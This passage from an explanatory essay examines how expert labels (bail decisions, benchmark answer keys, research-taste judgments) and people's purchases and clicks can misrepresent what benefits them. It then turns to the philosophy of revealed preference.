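Working with the program's manufacturer, they found that a label combining health and cost reduced the measured bias by 84%.

A patient's medical bill reflects many expert decisions about tests, referrals and operations, but it also depends on whether the patient managed to see an expert. The count of chronic conditions has the same problem to a lesser degree. A person who rarely sees a doctor receives few diagnoses, so the true difference in need may have been larger than the records showed.

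### Judges and the outcomes nobody sees

When police arrest someone in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. In the years covered by the best-known study of these decisions, state law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. That makes bail a good test of expert judgment, because the prediction is simple and the court records who turns up.

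*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of 758,027 defendants from 2008 to 2013. Judges released about 74% of them, and about 15% of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers trained a program to predict who would miss court from the current charge, the defendant's age and their criminal record, but not their race. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

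Comparing the program with judges is hard because the court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have come back. This is called the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions select which cases have a known outcome. It is hard to solve because judges see the defendant as well as the record. Suppose 100 people have identical records. Fifty have family in the courtroom, and 10% of them would skip court if released. The other fifty are alone, and 40% of them would skip court. A judge who notices the families releases only the first fifty. A program trained on the outcomes then predicts a 10% failure rate for everyone with this record and recommends releasing all 100, of whom 25 would not come back.

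The bail study gets around this by comparing lenient judges with much stricter ones. The courts assign cases almost at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. Suppose each judge sees 100 defendants, and the lenient judge releases 90 and the strict one 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten with the highest predicted risk, as if the program had jailed them. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. All of these people were actually released, so the researchers don't have to guess what a jailed person would have done. If 10 people in the program's group missed court and 13 in the strict judge's group did, the program chose better.

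The program did choose better than the stricter judges, who took many of their additional detainees from lower down its risk ranking rather than just jailing the next riskiest people. However, the comparison can only test decisions to jail people whom a lenient judge had released, so the program benefits from whatever that judge noticed in the courtroom.

To estimate the program's effect across the city, the researchers had to make assumptions about jailed defendants, chiefly that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. No court had tried the policy, but in a simulation based on these assumptions, it could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear.

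A judge may also have had good reasons that the prediction leaves out. For example, a judge who released a high-risk single parent may have judged the risk correctly but cared about the children. The researchers checked several other aims and found that the program could also reduce arrests for violent crime and racial disparities in jailing. They could not check every aim a judge might have. Still, the gains were large enough that mercy is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between the judges and the program, particularly since judges jailed many low-risk people.

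### Mistakes in the answer key

Developers of current AI models use experts' answers to test them, and sometimes to train them. One well-known test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, has 2,500 very hard questions from specialists around the world. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited its text-only chemistry and biology questions, using an AI system to search the literature and human experts to check a sample of the results. It estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's organisers also reviewed questions in these fields and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

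One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of it, and chemists expect it to be a solid. The specialist who wrote the question surely knew some chemistry, but the organisers wanted questions that AI models got wrong, and reviewers did not have to check an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

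Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong official answers, even when the experts are careful. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions and 5% of the official answers are wrong. If the models solve 80% of the 950 questions with correct official answers, 190 of those remain. All 50 questions with wrong official answers also remain, assuming that a model never happens to give the same wrong answer. Their share has risen from 5% to 21%. If the models solved 95% of the 950 questions, it would be about 51%.

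*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded leading physics benchmarks also found broken evaluations, and that the best models had nearly mastered these benchmarks. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished research calculations and kept the ones models could solve, to avoid selecting for problems that models fail. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web.

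The model's score looked lower at first because the organisers had marked several more answers wrong. When they checked with the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, the model's answer was right in every case. If a developer had used the original solutions for training, the reward would have penalised the model for correct answers where the specialists had made mistakes.

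The specialists could settle these disputes because anyone with the right training can repeat the steps of a calculation. But the model's disagreement prompted the second look, so an error that the model and the specialist both made could have gone unnoticed. This is unlikely to have changed the overall findings, since most of the answers were long decimals or sequences of numbers, which two parties would rarely get wrong in the same way unless they used the same faulty formula.

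### When expert opinion is the standard

Chandra and colleagues remark that physicists broadly share a sense of which problems are interesting, and that in their experience models do not yet have it, but they had no measurements of this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tried to measure a similar ability in models, telling which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the standard was the opinion of experienced researchers.

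A language model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four people judged each set of three proposals, first alone and then after talking with a partner. The answer key uses the 92 pairs of proposals that the same researcher scored at least two points apart while reporting strong confidence in both judgments. About 40% of the labels come from one person.

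Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models were close to the 50% expected by chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

The researchers' 77% came after a lot of filtering. Before any discussion, they agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. Discussion alone did not help. Afterwards, agreement with researchers outside the conversation was 49% over all pairs, and it reached 68% only where the person giving the label was strongly confident. Requiring a gap of two points raised it further. The test therefore covers the cases on which experts agree most, and is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

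Suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that each researcher independently finds it with probability a. Two researchers then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

which is 77% when a is about 87%. A model that matches the labels 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time. On these assumptions, the researchers are much better judges than the model, and by a wider margin than the raw scores suggest.

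The assumption that the researchers make mistakes independently may be wrong. If they all gave the same wrong answer on a fifth of the pairs and the right answer on the rest, they would always agree with each other, and a perfect judge would match their labels on 80% of the pairs. People who trained in the same few programmes and read the same papers could well share some mistakes. The experiment can't show whether they do, because it compares opinions only with other opinions.

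Some pairs may also have no right answer. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and classified the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. Discussion can correct these errors. In 23% the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and an experiment might settle these. In 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. More knowledge might not resolve those disagreements, and a model that differed from the researchers on these priorities would not be making a mistake.

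Some of the gap probably arose because the models and the researchers judged by different rules. Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is far worse than guessing. The instructions told the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models saw the same instructions but often judged by this anyway, and when Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

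The conditions also differed slightly, because the researchers could discuss the proposals with a colleague before settling on their scores, while each model judged alone. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE*, doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Other tests replace opinions with records of what researchers did. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, and scored them by how closely they matched what the same research communities published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. A brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly on this test. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how fast they gather citations, on the grounds that this favours methods many others can reuse. This ranking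 would presumably undervalue a careful proof that a popular method doesn't work. Both tests use proxy labels that measure success within a field, which is not always the same as being right.

Jaffe and Sherburn found that models already beat experts at choosing experiments when the choices are scored by results. But their models worked on problems that someone else had chosen, so this doesn't show that the researchers in TASTE were wrong about which problems deserve attention.

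### The case for expert labels

Most of the errors described so far are specific to individual experts, and combining several experts' labels can remove many of them. Suppose three doctors are each right 80% of the time and err independently. Their majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 of cases, or about 90%. Now suppose each doctor is still right 80% of the time overall, but all three make the same mistake on one case in ten and err independently on the rest. The majority is then right about 87% of the time, and adding more doctors who share that mistake cannot raise this above 90%.

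Real doctors show much the same pattern. In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (2016), Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues combined doctors' separate diagnoses of breast and skin cancer. When the doctors were similarly accurate, the group did better than its best member, but when accuracy varied widely, the best doctor did better than the group. Developers who pool labels should therefore find out how accurate each expert is. If they want the errors to be independent, they should also collect the judgments before the experts talk to one another, although discussion is still useful for catching a misreading.

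A program trained on many decisions does some of this pooling automatically. The bail researchers built a second program that predicted whether a judge would release a defendant, and following its predictions gave better results than the judges' own decisions. It had learned the judges' general policy without their inconsistency. A system that imitates experts can therefore reflect their expertise better than any single label does, though it also reproduces the errors they share.

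Training a program on people's decisions can also expose errors in those decisions. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues recall that when Amazon trained a program on its past hiring decisions, the program revealed a bias against women that people had missed when they looked at the decisions one at a time. They suggest training on people who decide well, such as safer drivers, instead of on everyone. But identifying those people again requires an outcome or another expert to check their decisions against.

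Experts sometimes know things that no general model does. Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, worked with a charity that helps homeless people and has about 40,000 notes on its meetings with them. Expert coders estimated that 4.6% of one year's notes recorded a milestone on the way to housing. Before training on the experts' labels, a language model found only about 1%, probably because the notes reflect the organisation's way of assessing progress. After training, it matched the experts' estimate. Checking every note by hand would have been impractical, so Chae and colleagues use a few expert labels to correct the errors in many more cheap ones. Their method treats the experts' labels as correct by definition, which seems fair when the question is what a colleague's note means.

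Outcomes are not a neutral standard for judging experts' labels. Arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, so a program that predicts arrests may learn about policing. A defendant can miss court because the bus was late. Two people with the same knee damage may report different levels of pain, and someone who has learned that complaining achieves nothing may report less than they feel. Outcomes also take time, and some decisions never produce one that can be observed. If a research group turns down a proposal, nobody finds out what the project would have discovered, and the opinion of people who know the field may be the only label available.

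## What do purchases and clicks say about what benefits people?

Kleinberg et al. imagine a smart pantry that orders more of whatever its owner eats. It never runs out of milk, and it occasionally orders a sample of something new that the owner turns out to like. But the owner cannot leave an open bag of crisps alone, so he has kept only a few small bags in the house. Because crisps always disappear quickly, the pantry switches to large bags and then orders more of them, and the owner ends up eating far more crisps than he wants to.

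The manufacturer wants him to be pleased with the pantry for years and then buy another, and nobody is trying to get him to eat crisps. The pantry fails because its designers treated what he eats as a measure of what is good for him.

Purchases and clicks should in one respect be better evidence of benefit than labels, because people choose for themselves and live with the results. How much this helps depends on what people know when they choose, whether they can stop, what everyone around them is doing and how much money they have.

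### Two selves and one more item

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model someone scrolling through posts or videos as having an impulsive self and a planning self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person automatically continues to the next one. Otherwise, the planning self looks ahead and decides whether to stay. The planning self also decides whether to open the app.

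The model needs four numbers:

- v is the average value of an item to the planning self, while it is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the planning self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

Until the planning self has had enough, which takes 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average, each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that, items bring nothing and still cost W each, but the person keeps scrolling for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked. This adds another p ÷ (1 − p) items on average. So for each visit:

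expected number of items = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the planning self stays away. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the person quits) | 0 |

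The company that runs the app sees only the middle column. As it makes its content more moreish, use rises steadily and then suddenly drops to zero, which may be why some of the heaviest users of social media abruptly delete their accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises use leaves the user with no benefit. In this example, that happens when p is about 0.91 and the person views 20 items per visit.

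A visit can also last 20 items because the content is good. If nothing hooks the impulsive self and q rises to 0.95, the person again views 20 items on average, but the benefit is 20. The company therefore can't tell from the length of a visit which kind of content it has. A well-intentioned outsider, such as someone who builds a browser plug-in to re-rank posts by past activity, would have the same difficulty.

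Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping content is often better content too. Suppose that v rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1. The benefit then rises from 10 to about 14.7 at p = 0.68, and falls to 0 at p = 0.95. A company that kept increasing use would help its users at first and harm them later, but its usage chart would rise throughout.

The model is a set of assumptions rather than evidence, including the assumption that the planning self's wishes are the person's real ones. It also assumes that users are unusually far-sighted. People who underestimate how long they will get stuck would keep opening the app after it stopped benefiting them, so the company might never see the sudden drop in use that could have warned it.

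### Paying extra for the same tablets

People can also buy the wrong thing even when they choose carefully, because they don't know enough about it. Headache remedies are a good test because the national brand and the shop's own brand can be physically the same product. The shop's version can cost a third as much, according to NBER's *Informed Shoppers and Brand Premiums* (2014). Someone who pays extra may prefer the famous brand, or may not know that the tablets are the same.

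In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2014) studied how pharmacists, who know what headache remedies contain, buy them for themselves. Pharmacists bought the national brand 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average shopper. If everyone bought headache remedies as pharmacists do, purchases of national brands would fall by about two-thirds. Pharmacists also tend to earn more than the average shopper, so they should be more willing to pay for a brand if they saw any advantage in it.

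A system that fitted the Boltzmann rule to these purchases would get log odds of about −2.3 for pharmacists and −1.0 for the average shopper. With β = 1, it would estimate that the brand name is worth 1.3 more to the average shopper than to a pharmacist. Much of this difference probably comes from shoppers being mistaken about what is in the packet, but the receipts would not show that.

The size of the mistake varies a lot between products. Chefs spend less of their budget for staples such as salt and sugar on national brands than similar people who aren't chefs, by 12 percentage points. But when Bronnenberg and colleagues extended the analysis to 50 categories of health products and 241 of food and drink, mistakes seemed to explain a sizable share of the extra people pay for branded health products, and a much smaller share for most food and drink. This makes sense, because people can taste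 whether they like a biscuit but can't easily tell whether a headache would have gone away by itself.

Comparing experts' purchases with other people's is a clever way to find mistakes without telling anyone what they ought to want. It works only for products that some buyers clearly understand better than others, as pharmacists do with medicines. For short videos, it is hard to say who would have that kind of expertise.

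### Limits that people set for themselves

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure how much social media use comes from a lack of self-control. Their 2020 experiment included roughly 2,000 American adults, according to *Digital addiction*, a Brookings summary of the work. One intervention temporarily paid people to use social media less. Their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media are habit-forming. The other intervention let people limit their own future screen time, which reduced their use substantially.

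The limits are evidence of temptation, like the detour around the doughnut shop, because people who already used their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have little reason to set them.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about half an hour for someone who spends 100 minutes a day on it. On this estimate, more than two-thirds of use has some other cause. The figure depends on the model, and the data come from 2020, when the pandemic changed how people spent their time at home.

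People in the experiment were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form, so the two-self model is too optimistic in assuming a far-sighted user. Habits also make it harder for a system to learn what users want from their clicks. If a change to an app raises use for a few weeks, some of the increase will last, and in later data it will look as though users had wanted to use the app more all along.

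### Products that people wish did not exist

Well-informed people with perfect self-control can still get stuck with a product they dislike. Suppose all the students at a college use an app that wastes their evenings, and each would be 5 better off if nobody had it. If one student quit on her own, she would miss every invitation and be 15 worse off than if she had stayed, so she stays. An observer who sees her refuse any payment below 15 to quit will infer that the app benefits her by 15, when its presence at the college makes her 5 worse off.

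The observer has measured what the app is worth to the user given that everyone else uses it, not how much she benefits from the app's existence. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that many college students who use TikTok or Instagram would prefer to live in a world without the platform.

Better information or a limit on screen time wouldn't solve these students' problem, because each is already making the best choice available to her. A system trained on their choices would need data on what they would choose as a group, which doesn't exist because each student chooses individually.

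### Money and time as votes

What people pay also depends on what they can afford. A buyer will pay at most

highest price = benefit ÷ worth of an extra pound to that buyer

Economists often assume that the worth of an extra pound, which is λ in Afriat's test, is inversely proportional to income. If a cleaner earns £20,000 and a banker earns £200,000, and a warm coat would benefit them equally, the cleaner might pay up to £40 for it and the banker up to £400. At a price of £80, only the banker buys one. A system that measured benefit by sales would record that coats benefit bankers but not cleaners, even though they would benefit both equally.

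This matters when a system pools many people's purchases to decide what to stock, what to design or whom to help. The hospital program that predicted spending instead of need failed partly for a similar reason. The problem is small when a system learns one person's tastes to serve that person, because an extra pound is worth about the same to them from one purchase to the next.

Clicks are free, but they give more weight to people with more time. Someone who scrolls for five hours a day produces about ten times as much data as someone who scrolls for half an hour. If self-control problems are worst among heavy users, a feed trained on everyone's clicks will learn disproportionately from the people whose clicks are least reliable.

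### What Twitter's users wanted to see

Social media companies rank posts mainly by predicting how users will react to them. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of reaction, including replying to a tweet and spending at least two minutes on it. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of ranking gives people what they say they want.

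In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each of them: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order. They said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations:

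| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents expressed in the tweet | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet picked by the algorithm was angrier than about 68% of the most recent tweets. A difference of 0.06 would mean that people preferred it to only 52% of them. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm. The algorithm therefore increased use but hardly increased how much people wanted what they saw, and they wanted the political tweets it picked less than the most recent political tweets.

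Milli and colleagues then tested a feed made up of the ten tweets, from each person's roughly 20, that the person said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. A platform that ranked posts by stated preference could therefore create an echo chamber, in which people mostly hear from those who agree with them.

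There may have been few polite tweets from political opponents to select, because there were only 20 tweets to choose from and the algorithm had picked half of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets that a reader wanted equally in favor of the less hostile one, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not get more tweets from their own side. This result is promising, but the analysis was exploratory. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study captured their feeds at a single moment.

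### Quick choices and slow choices

If impulse is the problem, systems that learn from quick choices should err more often than systems that learn from slow ones. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* by studying favouritism towards people of one's own race, which many people would disown.

In an online experiment, 981 Americans chose films recommended by strangers. The strangers' names, which suggested their race and gender, were assigned at random. People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, and people in a hurry were 3.1 points more likely. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no clear favouritism at either speed, so the evidence from people's own choices is mixed.

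The researchers then trained programs to rank the films. In the first experiment, a program trained on hurried choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, compared with about 1 place for a program trained on unhurried choices. In the second, the differences were 3.3 and 1.9 places, although the men's choices had shown no clear bias. Ranking can magnify a small bias. For example, if a program predicts that people will choose most films between 16% and 20% of the time, adding 3 percentage points to one film's prediction will move it past much of the list.

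Agan and colleagues ran a test outside the laboratory, using Facebook. Facebook's News Feed learns from how people react as they scroll through friends' posts. Its People You May Know program learns from whom people add as friends, a decision users report thinking harder about. The researchers examined the first 60 posts in the feeds of 662 American users, who rated how much they wanted to see each friend's post.

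Among posts that users wanted equally, News Feed placed those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. Own-race posts from the least wanted quarter ranked above posts by friends of other races from the next quarter up. For People You May Know, the researchers detected no favouritism and could rule out an effect larger than about 0.19 places. A smaller study of 200 users in India found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims, with a difference of 1.11 places in News Feed.

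Biased ranking can also add to the bias in users' clicks. Of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 44.7% came from their own group. The share was 50.5% among the first ten posts that News Feed showed, and 59.9% among the last ten that users had reacted to. These figures come from only 104 people, but they suggest how a ranking system could reinforce its own bias, since users' reactions become its next training data.

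The comparison between the two Facebook programs is only suggestive, because the programs differ in many ways besides how quickly people choose. The survey questions also differed, since the researchers asked how much people wanted to see each post but only how familiar each suggested friend was. Users might also have hidden their prejudices in the survey, though none of the 50 people the researchers asked guessed that the study was about race.

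In the Facebook audit, ranking by what people said they wanted would have shown them more from people of other races and religions, but in the Twitter audit it would have shown them less from political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, and not just on impulse. If so, slowing people down would not remove that preference.

### When a reply means disagreement

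A study of X (formerly Twitter) shows that even a slow choice can mislead. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values of 715 American users with those expressed in their feeds, using a standard list of 19 values such as tolerance, tradition and hedonism. The accounts people followed generally matched their values. But Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* reports that the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than ones that matched them.

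Most of what people did on X was consistent with their values, since they usually liked and reposted things they agreed with. But when they replied, it was often to object. Replies made up just 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet the algorithm seems to have given them much more weight than likes.

Suppose someone likes or reposts 93 posts that match her values and replies to 7 that offend her. If a reply counts 20 times as much as a like or repost, the offensive posts get a total weight of 140 and the agreeable ones 93, so the system will treat her as preferring the offensive posts. Writing a reply takes more thought than almost anything else people do on X, so this mistake has little to do with impulse. The designers assumed that people reply to posts because they want to see more like them,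 but people often reply because they think a post is wrong.

The effect was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, an account by members of the research team. They think this is because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. The study was observational, so it can't prove what caused the mismatch. A post that clashes with someone's values also isn't necessarily bad for them, since people can learn from opponents.

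X may since have corrected part of the mistake. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that angry replies had led people to see more posts that made them angry. He said the company had given predicted replies 15 times as much weight when the post came from a friend, and that this cut such content by an order of magnitude. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked the figure, but the idea is sensible. Replies to friends are usually friendly, so the new weighting better reflects what a reply means, without asking users anything.

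### Does a calmer feed cost users anything?

If people truly like outrage, they should enjoy a feed less when it contains less of it. William Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds, in a study published in *Nature* in May 2026. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that they randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters.

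Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The feed that limited extreme users contained less outrage and toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election people reported enjoying Bluesky more with it. Their clicks were therefore a poor guide to what they enjoyed. Bluesky's users lean left, though, and eight weeks around an election may not be typical.

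The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one did increase their engagement. It also shifted their political opinions towards conservative positions and changed which accounts they followed.

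Clicks are harder to learn from when algorithms influence what people want. Researchers often treat the accounts people follow as their considered choice and judge an algorithm against it. That standard isn't independent of the algorithm if the algorithm has already influenced whom people follow. A system that changes what people want can also raise its measured success without serving what they originally wanted.

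### The case for market choices

People who overrule a buyer's choice need to know more than the buyer, but they usually know less. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic version of this argument in 1945. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without knowing why. The price combines facts scattered among thousands of people, which no central planner could collect in full.

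Ordinary purchases similarly reflect what shoppers know about their own households. A woman may buy twice as much rice as usual because her sister is coming to stay, or avoid a healthy cereal because her son is allergic to nuts. Her pantry's designer would never think to ask about either. A pantry stocked from a nutritionist's list instead of her purchases would reflect none of this, and would probably serve her worse most weeks.

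Much of the evidence above against relying on purchases and clicks also shows that they contain real information about what people value. Mistakes explained little of what people pay for most branded food and drink. On Twitter, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, even though they disliked its political ones. Facebook's ranking favoured posts by people of users' own race, but it also tended to put the posts users most wanted nearer the top. A designer who ignored purchases and clicks would need another source for this information.

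Overruling people's choices also risks paternalism. The owner of the pantry wanted a few small bags of crisps, so a designer who decided that crisps were bad for him and stopped ordering them would get his wishes wrong too. The same behaviour can be a lapse for one person and a good decision for another. Someone who watches videos until two in the morning may be failing to go to bed, or may be sitting up with a baby. A company with the power to correct its customers' choices could also make corrections that favour its own products.

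This defence is much stronger for purchases than for clicks. Hayek's argument was about prices, which make people give something up for what they get. The pantry's manufacturer would learn more from whether owners buy a second pantry than from how fast they eat the crisps. For the same reason, renewing or cancelling a subscription should be better evidence than scrolling. But slow, costly choices only help with impulse, and other problems remain even when people choose carefully. People deliberately pay extra for identical tablets, students have good reasons to stay on an app they wish didn't exist, and the cleaner who can't afford a coat won't appear in the sales figures.

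Designers can sometimes avoid paternalism by letting people choose settings that override their own clicks. The screen-time limits in the 2020 experiment did this, as did the controls in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), which let people decide how much weight their feed should give to different values. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected the values they wanted, and these feeds differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

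Before the pantry arrived, its owner had set himself a limit of this kind by buying crisps in small bags, as his old receipts showed. Small bags usually cost more per gram than large ones, so someone who keeps buying them probably has a reason. A system that considered why he paid the higher price could have inferred from his purchases alone that he wanted some crisps, but not too many.

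## Is there a true utility for decisions to misrepresent?

The pantry owner's snacking misrepresented what he wanted only if he had a want separate from his eating, and no test would show how many crisps he really wanted. Errors about facts are simpler. If a radiologist calls a broken bone normal, the label is wrong whatever anyone believes about preferences.

Economists and philosophers disagree about what a person's choices could be evidence of. The choices might show only a pattern in what the person chooses. They might be imperfect evidence of what the person would choose if they made no mistakes. The person might form a preference only while choosing. Or what matters might be something like the person's health rather than a preference.

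### Preference as a pattern of choices

The best-known recent defence of Samuelson's early proposal to define preference by choice is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. They argue that economic models are about choices and that economic data record choices, so findings about the brain can neither support nor refute the models. We can learn how much risk someone will take with their savings from their investments, but not from a medical examination. In their usage, "she maximised her utility" means only that she chose consistently. Gul and Pesendorfer also reject the idea that economists should act as therapists who try to make people happier.

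That is a reasonable position for predicting how much less people will drive if petrol becomes more expensive. It is much less useful to the designers of an assistant, who usually hope to leave people better off. Defining utility as whatever people choose can't show that getting it is good for them, just as a thermostat consistently keeping a room at 20 degrees doesn't show that 20 degrees is good for the thermostat.

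The economist Amartya Sen, who made the classic objections, called the approach "definitional egoism" in *Rational Fools* (1977). Under its definitions, a woman who chooses consistently appears to maximise her own utility, even if she has devoted her life to other people. Sen noted that economists were not alone in treating choice as the only way to understand an attitude. He recalled an English literature exam in Calcutta that asked students to compare two women in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and say which they would choose.

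Sen had already argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that the approach leaves out other sources of information about what people prefer and how well their lives are going. He argued that it also assumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and the person's own welfare may be only one of them.

In *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, Osmani explains Sen's distinction between two ways of caring about others. Suppose a nurse gives up her Saturday to cover for a sick colleague. Sen calls this sympathy if the colleague's trouble upsets her, so that helping makes her feel better too. He calls it commitment if she would be happier at home but thinks she ought to go. Her diary looks the same in both cases, so an assistant that treated it as a record of what benefits her might find her more Saturday shifts even if she would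 be happier at home.

People also follow social rules, as Erna did when she left the last apple in the bowl. And they care about how an outcome comes about, which Sen thinks a rational person should take into account. A father who spends an afternoon baking a cake with his daughter wants to make it with her, so an assistant that ordered an identical cake would not have given him what he wanted.

Defenders of revealed preference can accept all of this and reply that the nurse's choice reveals her overall preference, including her sense of duty, and that nobody should have confused that preference with her welfare. This is a good reply, but it means giving up the claim that satisfying people's revealed preferences makes them better off.

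### What Sam thought he was eating

The philosopher Daniel Hausman raised a different problem, which affects preference as well as welfare. What people choose depends on what they believe, so choices alone can't show what they prefer. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, illustrates this with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. An observer who concluded that Sam prefers wasabi would predict his next meal badly.

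Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that economists need to know something about beliefs, but argues that they need it only to describe the options. As Beck explains the proposal, the description should match what the person believes about each option and include any feature that would change their choice if they believed it was present. Sam's choice would then be described as choosing a spoonful of what he took to be avocado. Once the options are described this way, a preference can still be just a pattern in the person's choices.

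Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* gives another example. A woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To make her choices consistent, an economist has to distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting. Thoma doubts that people usually have such detailed rankings in their minds. On a quiet day the woman just thinks coffee tastes nice. The detailed ranking is better understood as the economist's summary of what she does.

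Beck replies that believing an option has some feature changes what a person chooses only if the person cares about that feature. An economist who knows which features to list therefore already knows something about the person's motives, which Thoma hoped to leave out. Beck also considers an observer who sees the woman only on quiet days. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit all her recorded choices but misdescribe the process that produces them. An assistant that relied on it would bring her coffee before the meeting, when she would choose tea.

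A defender of Thoma could answer that the pattern includes the choices the woman would make, as well as those she has made. That seems right, but then the record of her past choices is only a sample of the pattern, and a sample can be misleading. So even if preferences are nothing but choices, decision data can misrepresent them.

### Looking for the preference behind the mistake

Many criticisms of decision data assume that people have better-informed or less impulsive preferences than the ones they act on. Economists have tried to identify these preferences without substituting their own opinions.

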